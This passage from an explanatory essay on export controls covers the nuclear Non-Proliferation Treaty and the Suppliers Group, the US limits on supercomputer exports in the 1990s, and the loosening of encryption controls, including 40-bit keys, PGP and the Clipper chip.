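Fear of falling behind also led the United States to share military technology. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. American intelligence agencies soon estimated that the Soviet Union could have as many as 500 such missiles by the early 1960s. John F. Kennedy ran for president in 1960 on the claim that the Eisenhower administration had let a "missile gap" open. Satellite photographs helped refute that claim. In September 1961 a national intelligence estimate put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers, and the United States was ahead.

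Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, told reporters in February 1961 that there was no missile gap, but the build-up continued. The next month Kennedy asked Congress for more missiles and missile submarines, and the United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Belief in the gap explains only part of this build-up, since the Air Force had wanted even more Minuteman missiles.

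The alarm of 1957 also led the United States to loosen controls. That December, NATO agreed to stockpile American warheads and base American missiles in Europe. In 1958 Congress amended the Atomic Energy Act so that the United States could again share weapon designs with Britain. Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb by then, so withholding the designs would have denied it much less than in 1946.

The wider policy of nuclear sharing was partly meant to discourage Western Europeans from building an independent nuclear force. But the historian Leopoldo Nuti, writing in Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), a collection of reviews of nonproliferation research, thinks that sharing increased their interest in nuclear weapons. It also weakened American control over some of the weapons, as a congressional committee found when it inspected bases in Europe in 1960. The intelligence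 estimates had exaggerated the Soviet lead, and the resulting alarm encouraged measures that involved more countries with nuclear weapons.

### The treaty the rivals negotiated together

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. The recognised nuclear powers promised not to pass on nuclear weapons. The other members promised not to acquire them and to accept IAEA inspections. In return, they would get help with civilian nuclear technology and a commitment from the nuclear powers to negotiate on disarmament. France and China stayed out until 1992, and India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

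Talk of a race tends to make agreement with the rival look naive, yet the United States and the Soviet Union wrote this treaty together. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, offers an explanation. One common view is that the treaty was a grand bargain, in which most states willingly gave up the bomb in return for benefits. Another is that it was a cartel, which the superpowers forced on everyone else. Coe and Vaynman combine the two views in a game-theoretic model, which works out what each government would do given what it expects the others to do.

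Most states in the model would rather go without nuclear weapons if others do too, but a few want them regardless. If nobody stops those few, their neighbours lose their reason to abstain, and the arrangement collapses. Coe and Vaynman assume that only the superpowers can stop a determined state, and that doing so is a heavy burden. Suppose that a world with few nuclear powers benefits the superpowers ten times as much as stopping one state burdens them. Stopping five holdouts would then be worthwhile, but stopping fifty would not. Enforcement is therefore worthwhile only if most states comply willingly, and those states will comply only if they expect enforcement against the rest.

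The superpowers also have to trust each other somewhat. If Washington restrains its allies while Moscow arms its own, Washington bears the burden of enforcement and also falls behind. Coe and Vaynman therefore think the treaty required an understanding between the two. They call it collusion because the superpowers reached it privately, sometimes disguised it, and put the burden on other states.

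The superpowers could have reached this understanding in the 1950s but did not because, in Coe and Vaynman's account, each still saw advantages in letting certain allies have the bomb. After France and China became nuclear powers and more troublesome allies, both superpowers became more willing to accept the burdens of enforcement.

For evidence, Coe and Vaynman examine how much the superpowers had to pressure other states to accept the treaty, and how they reacted when a state's nuclear activities looked suspicious. They find that the superpowers worked together against states seeking the bomb and generally avoided helping them. They conclude that the treaty and its enforcement slowed proliferation.

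Historians in the review forum accept that the superpowers colluded but dispute the cause and consistency of the collusion. Nuti argues that the superpowers came to terms mainly because the Soviet Union had caught up in nuclear forces, leaving each side vulnerable to the other. Both then had good reason to keep tight control over nuclear weapons and to stabilise Europe, above all by keeping the bomb from West Germany. He doubts that trouble with France or China was the main cause. A Soviet diplomat said at the time that the treaty was aimed at West Germany and that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension.

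If Nuti is right, the arms race helped produce the treaty, but only after it had made both sides vulnerable. The superpowers then cooperated to restrict other countries while continuing to build up their own arsenals.

He also finds exceptions to the model's account of enforcement. The Soviet Union did not criticise India's 1974 test, partly because India could help to balance China. The United States opposed Pakistan's nuclear programme until the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan made Pakistan a valuable partner. President Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, then said of the American objections, "we will now set that aside for the time being". Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria, so states other than the superpowers could also stop a nuclear programme. Coe and Vaynman also list Italy as an early supporter of the treaty that needed no pressure, but Nuti's own research shows that Italy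 resisted strongly and ratified only in 1975.

Elisabeth Roehrlich, another historian in the forum, asks how the theory accounts for earlier superpower cooperation, such as the creation of the IAEA and the partial test ban of 1963. She also warns against assuming that later policy guided earlier decisions. While promoting the treaty, President Johnson's officials claimed that every administration since 1945 had tried to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and they left out Atoms for Peace.

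These objections weaken the claim that the superpowers colluded consistently, but not its central point that rivals can cooperate to keep a technology from others without ending their own competition. In the cases Nuti describes, each rival gave way when enforcement would have meant losing a useful partner.

### The Suppliers Group and the theory of the nuclear market

India's test showed that a country outside the treaty could use imported civilian technology to build a bomb. The United States and the Soviet Union responded by organising the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their export rules. France and West Germany resisted but joined under pressure from both superpowers. In January 1976 the group adopted guidelines that discouraged members from selling enrichment and reprocessing plants, which produce the material for a bomb, to countries without them. Members could still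 sell reactors, subject to inspections.

Gheorghe considers this the turning point in the history of proliferation. She divides the participants in the nuclear market into suppliers, buyers and "thwarters", the great powers that try to stop dangerous sales. Suppliers mainly want market share. When there are many of them, a buyer can play them off against each other to get lower prices, better technology and weaker inspections. If a buyer has ten possible suppliers and invites four to compete, it can choose from 210 different groups. Suppliers feel the pressure even in private negotiations, because they know the buyer could go elsewhere.

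For great powers trying to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, the best remedy is a cartel in which every supplier follows the same rules. To run one, they must coordinate, share information and punish cheats. This is easiest when there is only one great power. With two, each can control the suppliers in its own camp, but intense rivalry gives each a reason to undermine the other's efforts. With three or more, agreement is harder still, and each is tempted to leave enforcement to the others. Great powers that cannot form a cartel may start selling the technology themselves to influence how buyers use it, as both superpowers did in the 1950s.

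| System of great powers | Predicted spread of nuclear weapons | Period and outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Two powers, intense rivalry | Steep growth | 1945–1974: seven new nuclear states |
| Two powers, mild rivalry | Slowdown | 1975–1990: two new nuclear states |
| One power | Plateau | 1991–2014: North Korea gained weapons, South Africa gave them up |
| Several powers, mild rivalry | Moderate rise | No example since 1945 |
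| Several powers, intense rivalry | Sharp rise | Possibly now beginning |

To test the theory, Gheorghe identified the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants. The number of suppliers rose during the early Cold War, and sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology fell sharply after the Suppliers Group formed. She also used archives and interviews to trace the nuclear programmes of India, South Korea and Romania.

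South Korea began seeking the ability to build a bomb in 1969, when President Nixon was reducing American military commitments abroad. It tried to buy heavy-water reactors from Canada and a reprocessing plant from France. The United States threatened to withhold funding for reactors it had already sold to South Korea, and persuaded France to withdraw its offer in return for compensation. Canada also threatened to withhold its reactors. South Korea began to back down in January 1976. The case supports the idea that a buyer loses its leverage when suppliers act together, but South Korea also depended on the United States for its defence, so American pressure might have worked without a formal cartel.

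In 1967 the Soviet Union offered Romania a power reactor on condition that it return the used fuel, which would have limited its access to plutonium. Romania turned to Western suppliers and eventually bought five Canadian reactors, after Canada made an offer so generous that the head of its own reactor company asked, "Are we that desperate?!" Nuti adds that the United States used the prospect of nuclear exports to encourage Romania's independence from Moscow. This is a direct example of rivalry spreading nuclear technology.

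The end of the Romanian programme fits the theory less well. In 1978, two years after the Suppliers Group adopted its guidelines, France sold Romania shielded chambers that could be used to extract plutonium, with less intrusive inspections than the Americans wanted. Romanian scientists extracted some plutonium in 1985. Romania gave up its nuclear ambitions after a revolution overthrew its dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu, in 1989. Gheorghe stresses that Romania could no longer buy what it needed, but the change of government may have mattered just as much.

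The figures for new nuclear states are also fragile, because they depend on when India is counted. They work out to about one new state every four years before 1975 and one every eight years from 1975 to 1990. India's test came in the last year of the first period, and Gheorghe acknowledges that some researchers do not count India as a nuclear state from that date. If India is counted from the 1980s instead, the rate is about one every five years in both periods. The fall in sales of sensitive plants does not depend on how India is counted, so it is stronger evidence that the cartel changed the market.

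The Suppliers Group survived the return of intense rivalry, which is a further difficulty for this argument. Relations between the superpowers deteriorated sharply after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, but Gheorghe herself quotes the analyst Mark Hibbs saying that they cooperated in running the group "without interruption". Intense rivalry may make a cartel hard to create without necessarily destroying an existing one.

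In a review of the article, Early (2020) proposes two simpler explanations for the decline in proliferation. One is that the rules became stronger as governments added treaties, export controls and nuclear-weapon-free zones, regardless of the balance of power. The other is that suppliers learned from experience which exports were dangerous. The United States did not fully understand this in the 1950s, but after India's test, it and other suppliers were unlikely to forget the danger.

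All three explanations fit the Cold War record, but they lead to different predictions. Gheorghe expects nuclear weapons to spread faster as China and Russia challenge American dominance. If suppliers have learned from experience, they should remain cautious even when several great powers compete. Early wrote that a sharp rise in proliferation and in transfers of enrichment and reprocessing technology over the following 10 to 20 years would settle the matter in Gheorghe's favour.

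Early signs are mixed. In January 2026 the Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* described a serious decline in joint enforcement. Russia, which has bought arms from Iran and North Korea for its war in Ukraine, now opposes American pressure on their nuclear programmes, and China has obstructed further UN sanctions against North Korea. The decline fits the prediction that rivalry weakens cooperation, but it would take a surge in sales of sensitive plants to distinguish the theory from its competitors.

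### How much proliferation did the controls prevent?

Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than officials once expected. In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have them by the 1970s. According to Asterisk, he relied on a secret study that named eight likely newcomers by 1973. Of those eight, only China and Israel had the bomb by then. India tested a year later and South Africa built a small arsenal that it later dismantled, but Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany never acquired one. After India's test the CIA listed ten more potential nuclear powers, yet only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have built weapons since.

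The gap between forecast and outcome overstates what export controls achieved, because many forecasters assumed that any country able to build a bomb would do so. Robichaud argues in Asterisk that most countries weighed the advantages and disadvantages and decided against it. Export controls made a bomb harder to build, and the threat of sanctions made pursuing one riskier. Allies under American or Soviet protection had less need for one, and a growing norm against acquiring nuclear weapons made them less attractive. These factors worked together, so it is hard to say how many bombs export controls alone prevented.

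The record of states that did want the bomb is a better test. Gheorghe, in *Market of Doom*, counts more than thirty, of which ten succeeded. Some got around the controls. North Korea and Iran, for example, obtained enrichment technology from Pakistan, which was outside the Suppliers Group. Even then, controls could make a programme slower and more expensive, as the political scientist Lisa Langdon Koch argues in *Frustration and Delay* (2019). A government that cannot buy a working plant has to develop the technology itself or smuggle in components, and it may spend years on problems that a supplier could have solved.

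Such a delay can last longer than the government that wanted the bomb. Before France cancelled its sale to South Korea, American analysts thought the country could have a nuclear weapon within ten years. South Korean scientists later experimented with enriching uranium but could not produce enough for a bomb. President Park Chung-hee, who had started the weapons effort, was assassinated in 1979. Chun Doo-hwan, who became president in 1980, had decided by 1981 to end it.

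## Why were controls on powerful computers tightened and then loosened?

A computer that only a weapons laboratory can afford may be ordinary office equipment ten years later, whereas a plant that could extract plutonium in 1976 could still do so in 1990, so suppliers had the same reason to withhold it. In 1992 the United States counted any machine that could perform 195 million operations per second as a supercomputer. By 2002 it let exporters sell machines nearly a thousand times as fast to civilian buyers in China without a licence. The limits rose mainly because ordinary computers kept exceeding them. Over the same years Congress, worried about Russia and then increasingly about China, added new checks on sales.

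### CoCom and the Bucy report

The United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) in 1949 to keep strategic goods from the Soviet bloc. Its members agreed on a common list of controlled goods and could block one another's exports. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, contrast this veto with the Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced CoCom in 1996 and lets one member sell a product that another has just refused to sell.

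CoCom's treatment of China depended on diplomacy as well as technology. After China entered the Korean War, Kot writes, CoCom's members embargoed it more strictly than they did the Soviet Union. The European and Japanese members dropped the extra restrictions in 1958, but the United States kept its own until 1971. In the 1980s the United States wanted China as a counterweight to the Soviet Union, which gave it a reason to allow more sales. Between 1985 and 1987 CoCom let members sell China a range of computers and chipmaking equipment without its prior approval.

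In 1976 a Pentagon task force led by J. Fred Bucy, an executive at Texas Instruments, recommended strict controls on design and manufacturing know-how and on key production equipment, and lighter controls on most finished products. The Bucy report reasoned that a country that buys a factory, along with engineers to train its staff, can make and improve computers itself, which it can't do just by buying a computer. The aim was to preserve lead time, the number of years by which American military technology was ahead. Congress drew on this idea in 1979, when it required the Defense Department to list militarily critical technologies. But governments kept controlling finished computers too, perhaps because a machine is easier to define in a regulation than an engineer's experience.

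Soviet computing did fall far behind. McLoughlin and Fergusson think the collapse of the Eastern bloc revealed CoCom's effect, because it confirmed how poor the bloc's technology was. *Export Controls* (1998), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, cites observers who put Russian computing 3 to 10 years behind the West, but it also mentions economic problems and a lack of customers. Soviet planners had themselves decided in the late 1960s to copy an existing IBM design, which committed them to following IBM. The lag alone therefore cannot show how much CoCom achieved.

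Western companies lost sales because of the controls. The National Academies estimated in their 1987 report *Balancing the National Interest* that the controls cost American exporters $9.3 billion a year, according to *Export Controls Industrial Policy in Reverse*. That critique argues that the cumulative cost was far higher, because the controls fell most heavily on the newest products, where American firms had their greatest advantage. Any such figure depends on a guess about what foreign customers would have bought without the controls.

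### A limit that ordinary computers kept overtaking

In the 1990s the United States measured computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), or how fast a machine could work in principle. How quickly a machine finishes a particular job also depends on things like the speed of its memory.

From January 1996 the rules sorted countries into four tiers. Western Europe and Japan, in Tier 1, needed no licences, while Tier 4, which included Iran and North Korea, could buy almost nothing. The disputes were mostly about Tier 3, a group of 50 countries including China, Russia, India and Israel. Civilian buyers there could buy computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence, but the limit for military buyers was 2,000.

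The first two rows below give the general definition of a supercomputer. The others give the limit for civilian buyers in Tier 3.

| Date announced | Limit (MTOPS) | Multiple of 1992 limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | 1 |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 8 |
| October 1995, in force January 1996 | 7,000 | 36 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 63 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 103 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 144 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 436 |
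| January 2002 | 190,000 | 974 |

The limit doubled about once a year on average. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) had called fixed limits for supercomputers obsolete before the first of these limits took effect. By 1995 a single-processor workstation could reach 200 to 500 MTOPS, enough to have counted as a supercomputer three years earlier.

Manufacturers' figures in GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) show that commercial hardware exceeded the next limits. In October 1999 a single Motorola G4 chip reached 2,469 MTOPS, above the 2,000 that a military buyer in Tier 3 could get without a licence. A server with eight Intel Pentium III Xeon chips reached 8,983, above the civilian limit of 7,000 that had applied until that July. The processors were mostly free of controls, so a civilian buyer in China could import the parts and assemble such a server.

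The limits announced in July 1999 closely matched the speeds of the servers that Intel expected to have on the market a year later. A server with four of its new chips would reach 6,250 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), just under the new military limit of 6,500. One with eight chips would reach 12,251, just under the new civilian limit of 12,300.

In 2002 the government went further and raised the limit before computers that powerful were common. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, the new limit of 190,000 MTOPS reportedly matched a server with 32 of Intel's Itanium chips. IT World Canada reported that GAO later found such servers had not become widely available, and that only one of the ten companies it surveyed had one. Still, by 2004 most new desktop computers reached 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, 30 to 60 times the 1992 definition of a supercomputer.

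In December 2005 the Wassenaar members adopted a new measure based on trillions of calculations per second. Even with the larger unit, a fixed limit would cover more and more ordinary products as technology improved. The AI chip controls of the 2020s again used performance thresholds.

### Linking many small machines

A buyer could also get around the limit by linking uncontrolled computers into a cluster. In April 1998, staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory built a cluster called Avalon from 70 ordinary processors in four days. It cost $150,000 and reached almost 38,000 MTOPS, more than five times the limit then in force for civilian buyers in China.

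GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the control system ineffective because people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, while the licensing limit for a single machine was 28,000. One research centre in India, a Tier 3 country, had its own cluster. Analysts at Lawrence Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, warned that ignoring clusters created "a false sense of security".

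But a cluster could not always replace a supercomputer. The Los Alamos staff told GAO that clusters were harder to run than to build, because without a manufacturer's software people had to schedule jobs and move data by hand. The processors also spent much of their time waiting for data from one another. A well-tuned program on a Cray supercomputer could reach 80 to 90 percent of the machine's peak speed, while programs on parallel machines typically reached 10 to 20 percent. If the MTOPS rating is taken as the peak, a cluster rated at 70,000 MTOPS would deliver roughly 7,000 to 14,000, while a Cray C90 rated at 21,000 would deliver about 17,000 to 19,000.

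Clusters therefore worked best on problems that divide into independent parts, and less well on problems where a change at one point affects the calculation everywhere else, as is common in weapons research. The limit still obstructed some military work, but officials could not tell which work from the single number it set.

### When is a limit worth having?

The Commerce and Defense Departments commissioned Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart to study the controls. Their 1995 report, *Building on the Basics*, proposed comparing the most powerful computer that a buyer could get despite the controls with the least powerful computer adequate for some important military use. A control is worth having only if the second is more powerful than the first, and the performance limit should then lie between them.

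The follow-up study, Goodman, Wolcott and Homer's *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), spelled out three premises for export controls. Some important military problems must need powerful computers, or be solvable only in a badly degraded form without them. Some country of concern must have the scientific and military ability to pursue those problems. And the computers must have features that make them controllable.

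In 1995 the researchers concluded that governments could no longer control machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS, and that by 1997 the same would be true of machines up to 7,000. Many American military programs ran on machines of about 7,000 MTOPS, or of 10,000 and above, so a limit of 7,000 could still keep buyers from getting the computing power those programs used. If buyers could get 15,000 MTOPS anyway, a limit would not keep them from a use that needs 10,000.

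To judge whether a computer could be controlled, the researchers considered who made it, its power, size and price, how easily a user could upgrade it, how many units the makers sold, and whether they sold through resellers. A manufacturer can keep track of twenty room-sized machines that its own engineers installed, but not of thousands of small ones sold through dealers. They assumed that a model became uncontrollable after about two years on the open market, when the first owners began replacing their machines.

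GAO found that the 1995 study offered no empirical evidence that the machines were uncontrollable and did not calculate what controlling them would cost. The study also did not assess what foreign militaries could do with the computers, although the government had requested that assessment. Its principal author said that the government had not collected the necessary data. The administration raised the limits anyway, without a threat assessment of its own. Officials also could not explain why they set the military limit at 2,000 MTOPS when, according to their own study, machines twice as powerful were uncontrollable.

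GAO disagreed with the Commerce Department about what "available" means. GAO concluded that Tier 3 countries could not readily get machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions. American companies and their subsidiaries dominated the world market, and the few foreign suppliers had export controls of their own. China's own computers reached perhaps 2,500 MTOPS and India's about 2,000. Commerce called this view of foreign availability an outdated Cold War concept because American machines were already so widespread that nobody could control them.

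Both claims could be true, but under Commerce's reasoning each loosening helped to justify the next. Raising the limit put more machines into circulation, which officials could then cite as evidence that such machines were uncontrollable. American firms exported 23 computers of between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS to China without licences in 1996 and 123 in 1997, and planned to export 434 in the first nine months of 1998.

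Establishing how much computing power a military use requires was just as hard. American engineers designed the F-22, then the country's most advanced fighter, on a Cray of only 958 MTOPS. Researchers tend to use the fastest machine they can afford, so the computer they use does not show the minimum they need. In July 1999 President Clinton told Congress that no performance level was too low for significant military use.

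An Energy Department study from June 1998 was more useful because it looked at particular countries. It found that the value of a faster computer to a nuclear programme depends on how complex the weapon is and, above all, on whether the country has good data from earlier tests. China stood to gain most, especially if it stopped nuclear testing. India and Pakistan might be able to make better use of machines of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS after their tests that May, while a new nuclear state building a simple bomb would need only personal computers. The government had set a single limit for all 50 Tier 3 countries two and a half years before the study, without accounting for these differences.

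GAO made the same complaint about later increases. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2001), the January 2001 decision still lacked an assessment of how military uses of computers at the new level would affect national security. GAO criticised both the controls as ineffective and the loosening as unjustified. These criticisms are compatible, because the failure of one kind of control did not show that the computers were harmless or that no other control would work.

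### How Congress tightened the procedures while the limits rose

The end of the Cold War weakened the case for restricting computers. Kot describes a "Run Faster" coalition of officials who argued that American security depended on staying ahead rather than holding others back. They reasoned that if the United States refused a sale that its allies would make, American companies would lose money and the military, which increasingly bought commercial technology, would suffer too. The National Security Agency, which had actively reviewed export licences for supercomputers, had withdrawn from the debate by 1995, citing the health of the industry.

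Commerce approved 395 licences in fiscal year 1995 and 42 in 1997. Under the new rules, exporters had to work out for themselves whether a buyer in China was civilian or military, often without information that only the government had.

The computer industry argued that controls gave markets to foreign rivals, who would invest the profits in research and eventually overtake American firms. GAO's findings did not support this for powerful machines in the 1990s. GAO identified three Japanese companies as global competitors. Two had made no sales to Tier 3 countries, and the third supplied no usable figures. Japan had also coordinated its supercomputer controls with the United States since 1984. Even in 2004, after most of the loosening, China bought only about 3 percent of American computer exports.

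The industry had more to lose from controls on ordinary computers than from controls on powerful ones. American exports of high-performance computers to China and Hong Kong were worth about $86 million over nearly six years. By one estimate, American firms could expect about $1.8 billion a year from China's market for personal computers and workstations. As processors improved, a fixed performance limit would eventually have required licences for that much larger trade.

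Some powerful computers then turned out to have reached military users. A Russian nuclear weapons laboratory had obtained IBM computers without the required licences, and a Sun Microsystems computer had gone to a military research institute in Changsha, China. The Sun computer was returned to the United States in November 1997, and an IBM subsidiary later pleaded guilty over the Russian sales and paid an $8.5 million fine. According to GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers*, such exports led Congress to tighten the rules.

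Congress tightened the controls in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1998, which it passed in November 1997. Exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before selling any machine above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. If Commerce, Defense, State or Energy objected within ten days, the sale needed a licence. Officials also had to check the computers after delivery, and the president had to justify any increase in the limits to Congress.

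These procedures stopped few sales. By August 1999 the government had approved exports of 4,092 high-performance computers to Tier 3 countries, including 1,924 to China, and only 141 of the total had needed a licence. China allowed no inspections until June 1998. A successful inspection showed only that the computer was where it should be, since finding out what it was used for required experts and access to its internal records. By January 2002 the inspectors had a backlog of about 700 visits.

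In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox to investigate whether American satellite companies had passed technology to China. The committee also looked at computers. In the public version of its report, released in May 1999, it concluded that Chinese buyers had evaded American controls, that officials had monitored sales poorly, and that private and state firms in China were hard to tell apart. It called for annual threat assessments and for lower limits if China refused open inspections. McLoughlin and Fergusson describe the defence act as partly a response to this report, but Congress had passed the act eighteen months earlier.

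Two months after the Cox report, President Clinton raised the limits. He raised them twice more in 2000 and again in January 2001, when he said that he would prefer to end the controls but that the defence act prevented it. President George W. Bush more than doubled the limit in 2002. Congress kept the procedures in place, and in May 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing them.

The limits rose after the Cox report, loosening the controls. If belief in a rivalry with China had determined the limits, they should have fallen. The explanations based on foreign capability and commercial lobbying both predict the rise, but they are hard to separate here because processors improved while the industry was lobbying. The industry also often supplied the evidence for the increases. GAO thought the administration had relied too heavily on trade associations and major manufacturers to justify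 the 2002 change.

Both sides continued to argue from national security. Senator Jon Kyl said that the United States should not arm countries that threatened it. Clinton argued in his July 1999 report to Congress that outdated limits would hurt the computer industry and therefore its ability to make products for the military. Fear of China led to more notifications and inspections, but it did not keep the limits below the performance of ordinary servers.

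### Did refusals create PARAM and Sunway TaihuLight?

Opponents of export controls often say that refusing a sale only encourages the buyer to build a substitute. India's PARAM and China's Sunway TaihuLight are well-known examples. How well each one supports the argument depends partly on whether work on it had begun before the refusal.

India's National Aeronautical Laboratory in Bangalore had a parallel computer called Flosolver running by the end of 1986. In 1987 the United States refused to sell India the Cray supercomputer it wanted, for fear that India would use it in weapons research, but allowed the sale of a less powerful model for weather forecasting. India then set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing to build a supercomputer, and the centre completed the first PARAM in 1991. Indian engineers already had relevant experience, but the refusal helps to explain why the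 government paid for a national programme.

The first PARAM was an Indian design built from British-made processors, and later models used American ones. India could therefore build its own machine, but it still needed foreign chips. American energy officials believed that PARAM reached about 2,000 MTOPS in 1998, although India did not let them test it. Even with PARAM, India kept buying American machines. American firms exported 19 high-performance computers to India without individual licences between January 1996 and September 1997.

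In 2015 the United States refused to let Intel supply chips for an upgrade of Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest supercomputer, citing links to nuclear weapons work. In June 2016 China unveiled Sunway TaihuLight, which was almost three times as fast and used processors designed in China.

But TaihuLight came from a different group of developers, who had been working on Sunway processors since the 2000s. An earlier supercomputer, Sunway BlueLight, was already using them in 2011. Designing a new processor and building a machine with about 41,000 copies of it would normally take much longer than the fourteen months between the refusal and TaihuLight's debut. The refusal did not start the project, though it may have made the project more important to the Chinese government.

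The upgrade of Tianhe-2 is a better test. The refusal did lead its builders to replace the Intel chips with a Chinese accelerator called Matrix-2000, and the upgraded machine was running by 2018. But they presented their plans for the accelerator within months of the refusal, so they had probably begun work on it beforehand.

In both countries, the refusal led to more money or a larger role for engineers who already had earlier work to build on. Selling the chips might not have prevented this, because China developed its Sunway processors while its supercomputer centres could still buy from Intel.

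## Why did the United States give up most controls on encryption?

Until 1996 American law classed most strong encryption as a munition, and in January 2000 the government lifted most of the controls on commercial products. By then foreign firms were selling strong encryption, and the internet had made it a necessity for every bank and online shop. Supporters and opponents of the controls had argued for most of a decade about spying, privacy and lost sales, but they rarely mentioned a technology race.

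### What the government was protecting

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the export controls were meant to delay the spread of strong encryption abroad and to let the government monitor and influence what companies developed. Both purposes served signals intelligence, the interception of foreign communications, which is the work of the National Security Agency (NSA).

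The encryption controls were strategic denial, although they applied to nearly every foreign buyer, not just one named rival. The United States could already read many other countries' messages and wanted to keep doing so for as long as possible. Officials did not usually claim that a rival was about to overtake the United States. The case therefore shows that a policy of denial can begin and end with little use of an arms-race narrative.

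Because encryption was classed as a munition, the State Department could refuse an export licence on general grounds of national interest, take as long as it liked and ignore whether similar products were available abroad. Exporters could not challenge its decision in court. The Commerce Department, which handled dual-use goods, normally had 120 days to decide and had to consider foreign availability. America's allies were already less strict. Koops's *Crypto Law Survey* (2005) reports that CoCom decided in 1991 to allow exports of mass-market encryption software, but that the United States kept its own rules.

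### Why a 40-bit key is weak

In 1992 the government agreed with the Software Publishers Association to treat some mass-market software as dual-use if its keys were 40 bits or shorter. Each bit is a 0 or a 1, so a 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. An attacker can try them all, and on average will find the right one after trying half of them.

In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) did this with one $83,000 graphics computer, which tested about 830,000 keys a second. A full search at that rate would take 15 days, but the student found the key in eight. The previous summer a French researcher, Damien Doligez, had also taken eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers.

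Each extra bit in a key doubles the number of keys to try. The US government's own Data Encryption Standard (DES) used 56-bit keys, so there were 65,536 times as many to try as with 40-bit keys, and the student's computer would have needed about 2,750 years. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, built a specialised machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in under three days. Keys of 128 bits, which were already in use, were far too long to find this way.

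The National Research Council found no analytical basis for the figure of 40 bits and thought it was probably a political compromise. The same agreement set a lesser-known limit of 512 bits on the public-key step, in which two computers agree on a secret key. The two numbers are not comparable, because an attacker breaks the public-key step by solving a mathematical problem, such as factoring a large number, rather than by trying every key.

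The export limits also weakened encryption inside the United States, where the law did not restrict it. Netscape sold a boxed version of its web browser with keys of up to 128 bits, but the version on its website had to use 40-bit keys because foreigners could download it. Most Americans used the download because it was more convenient. Other companies preferred to make a single product for every market, and that product had to meet the export limits.

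### PGP and the Clipper chip

In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email and files. Copies soon spread abroad over the internet. The government spent about three years investigating Zimmermann for exporting a munition, then closed the case in January 1996 without charging him.

By then MIT Press had published PGP's source code, the human-readable text of the program, as a book. Officials had ruled in 1994 that a textbook containing complete encryption programs could be exported without a licence, but that a disk with the same programs could not.

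PGP showed that the government could not keep strong encryption from a determined foreigner. But the National Research Council thought free programs like it were a smaller threat to intelligence than encryption built into ordinary software. The free programs were inconvenient and came with little support, so fewer people used them. The government could therefore still benefit from keeping strong encryption out of exported browsers, even if it could not stop PGP.

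In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed key escrow, which would let people use strong encryption while the government kept a way to decrypt it. Its Clipper chip, designed for telephones, used 80-bit keys. Each chip also had its own built-in key, which the government would split between two agencies. Investigators with legal authority could combine the halves and listen in.

Civil-liberties groups and much of the industry opposed the chip, and few people bought it. It also had a technical flaw. Every call carried a block of data that investigators needed to identify the chip's key, but the receiving chip checked this block with only a 16-bit code. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that after about 65,000 tries a user could find a fake block that passed the check, and so keep the encryption while defeating the escrow.

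The administration tried again with software in 1995, offering to relax controls on 64-bit products if their keys were "properly escrowed". From 1996 it favoured products with a similar feature called key recovery. This made American products harder to sell. In 1998 a committee advising the president on encryption exports reported that foreign governments and security firms often told customers that all American encryption had a back door (quoted in Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999, *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*).

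### The Bernstein case and the move to Commerce

Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as a doctoral student at Berkeley. In 1992 he asked the State Department whether he could publish it. Officials told him he needed a licence for both the program and the academic paper describing it. He sued in 1995, and in April 1996 a federal judge ruled that source code was speech protected by the First Amendment.

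That November President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods. Exporters gained less than they might have expected. *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (Clinton, 1996), his executive order, exempted encryption from the usual rules on foreign availability because exports could do harm even where foreigners sold comparable products. Clinton also gave the Justice Department a vote on licensing and declared that the government controlled encryption software for its "functional capacity", not for any information it conveyed. The last point looks like a reply to the Bernstein ruling.

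After encryption moved to a trade agency, the security agencies still had a say over licences, and the main liberalisation took another three years. This delay suggests that bureaucratic interest did not determine the policy. If it had, the move should have loosened the controls quickly.

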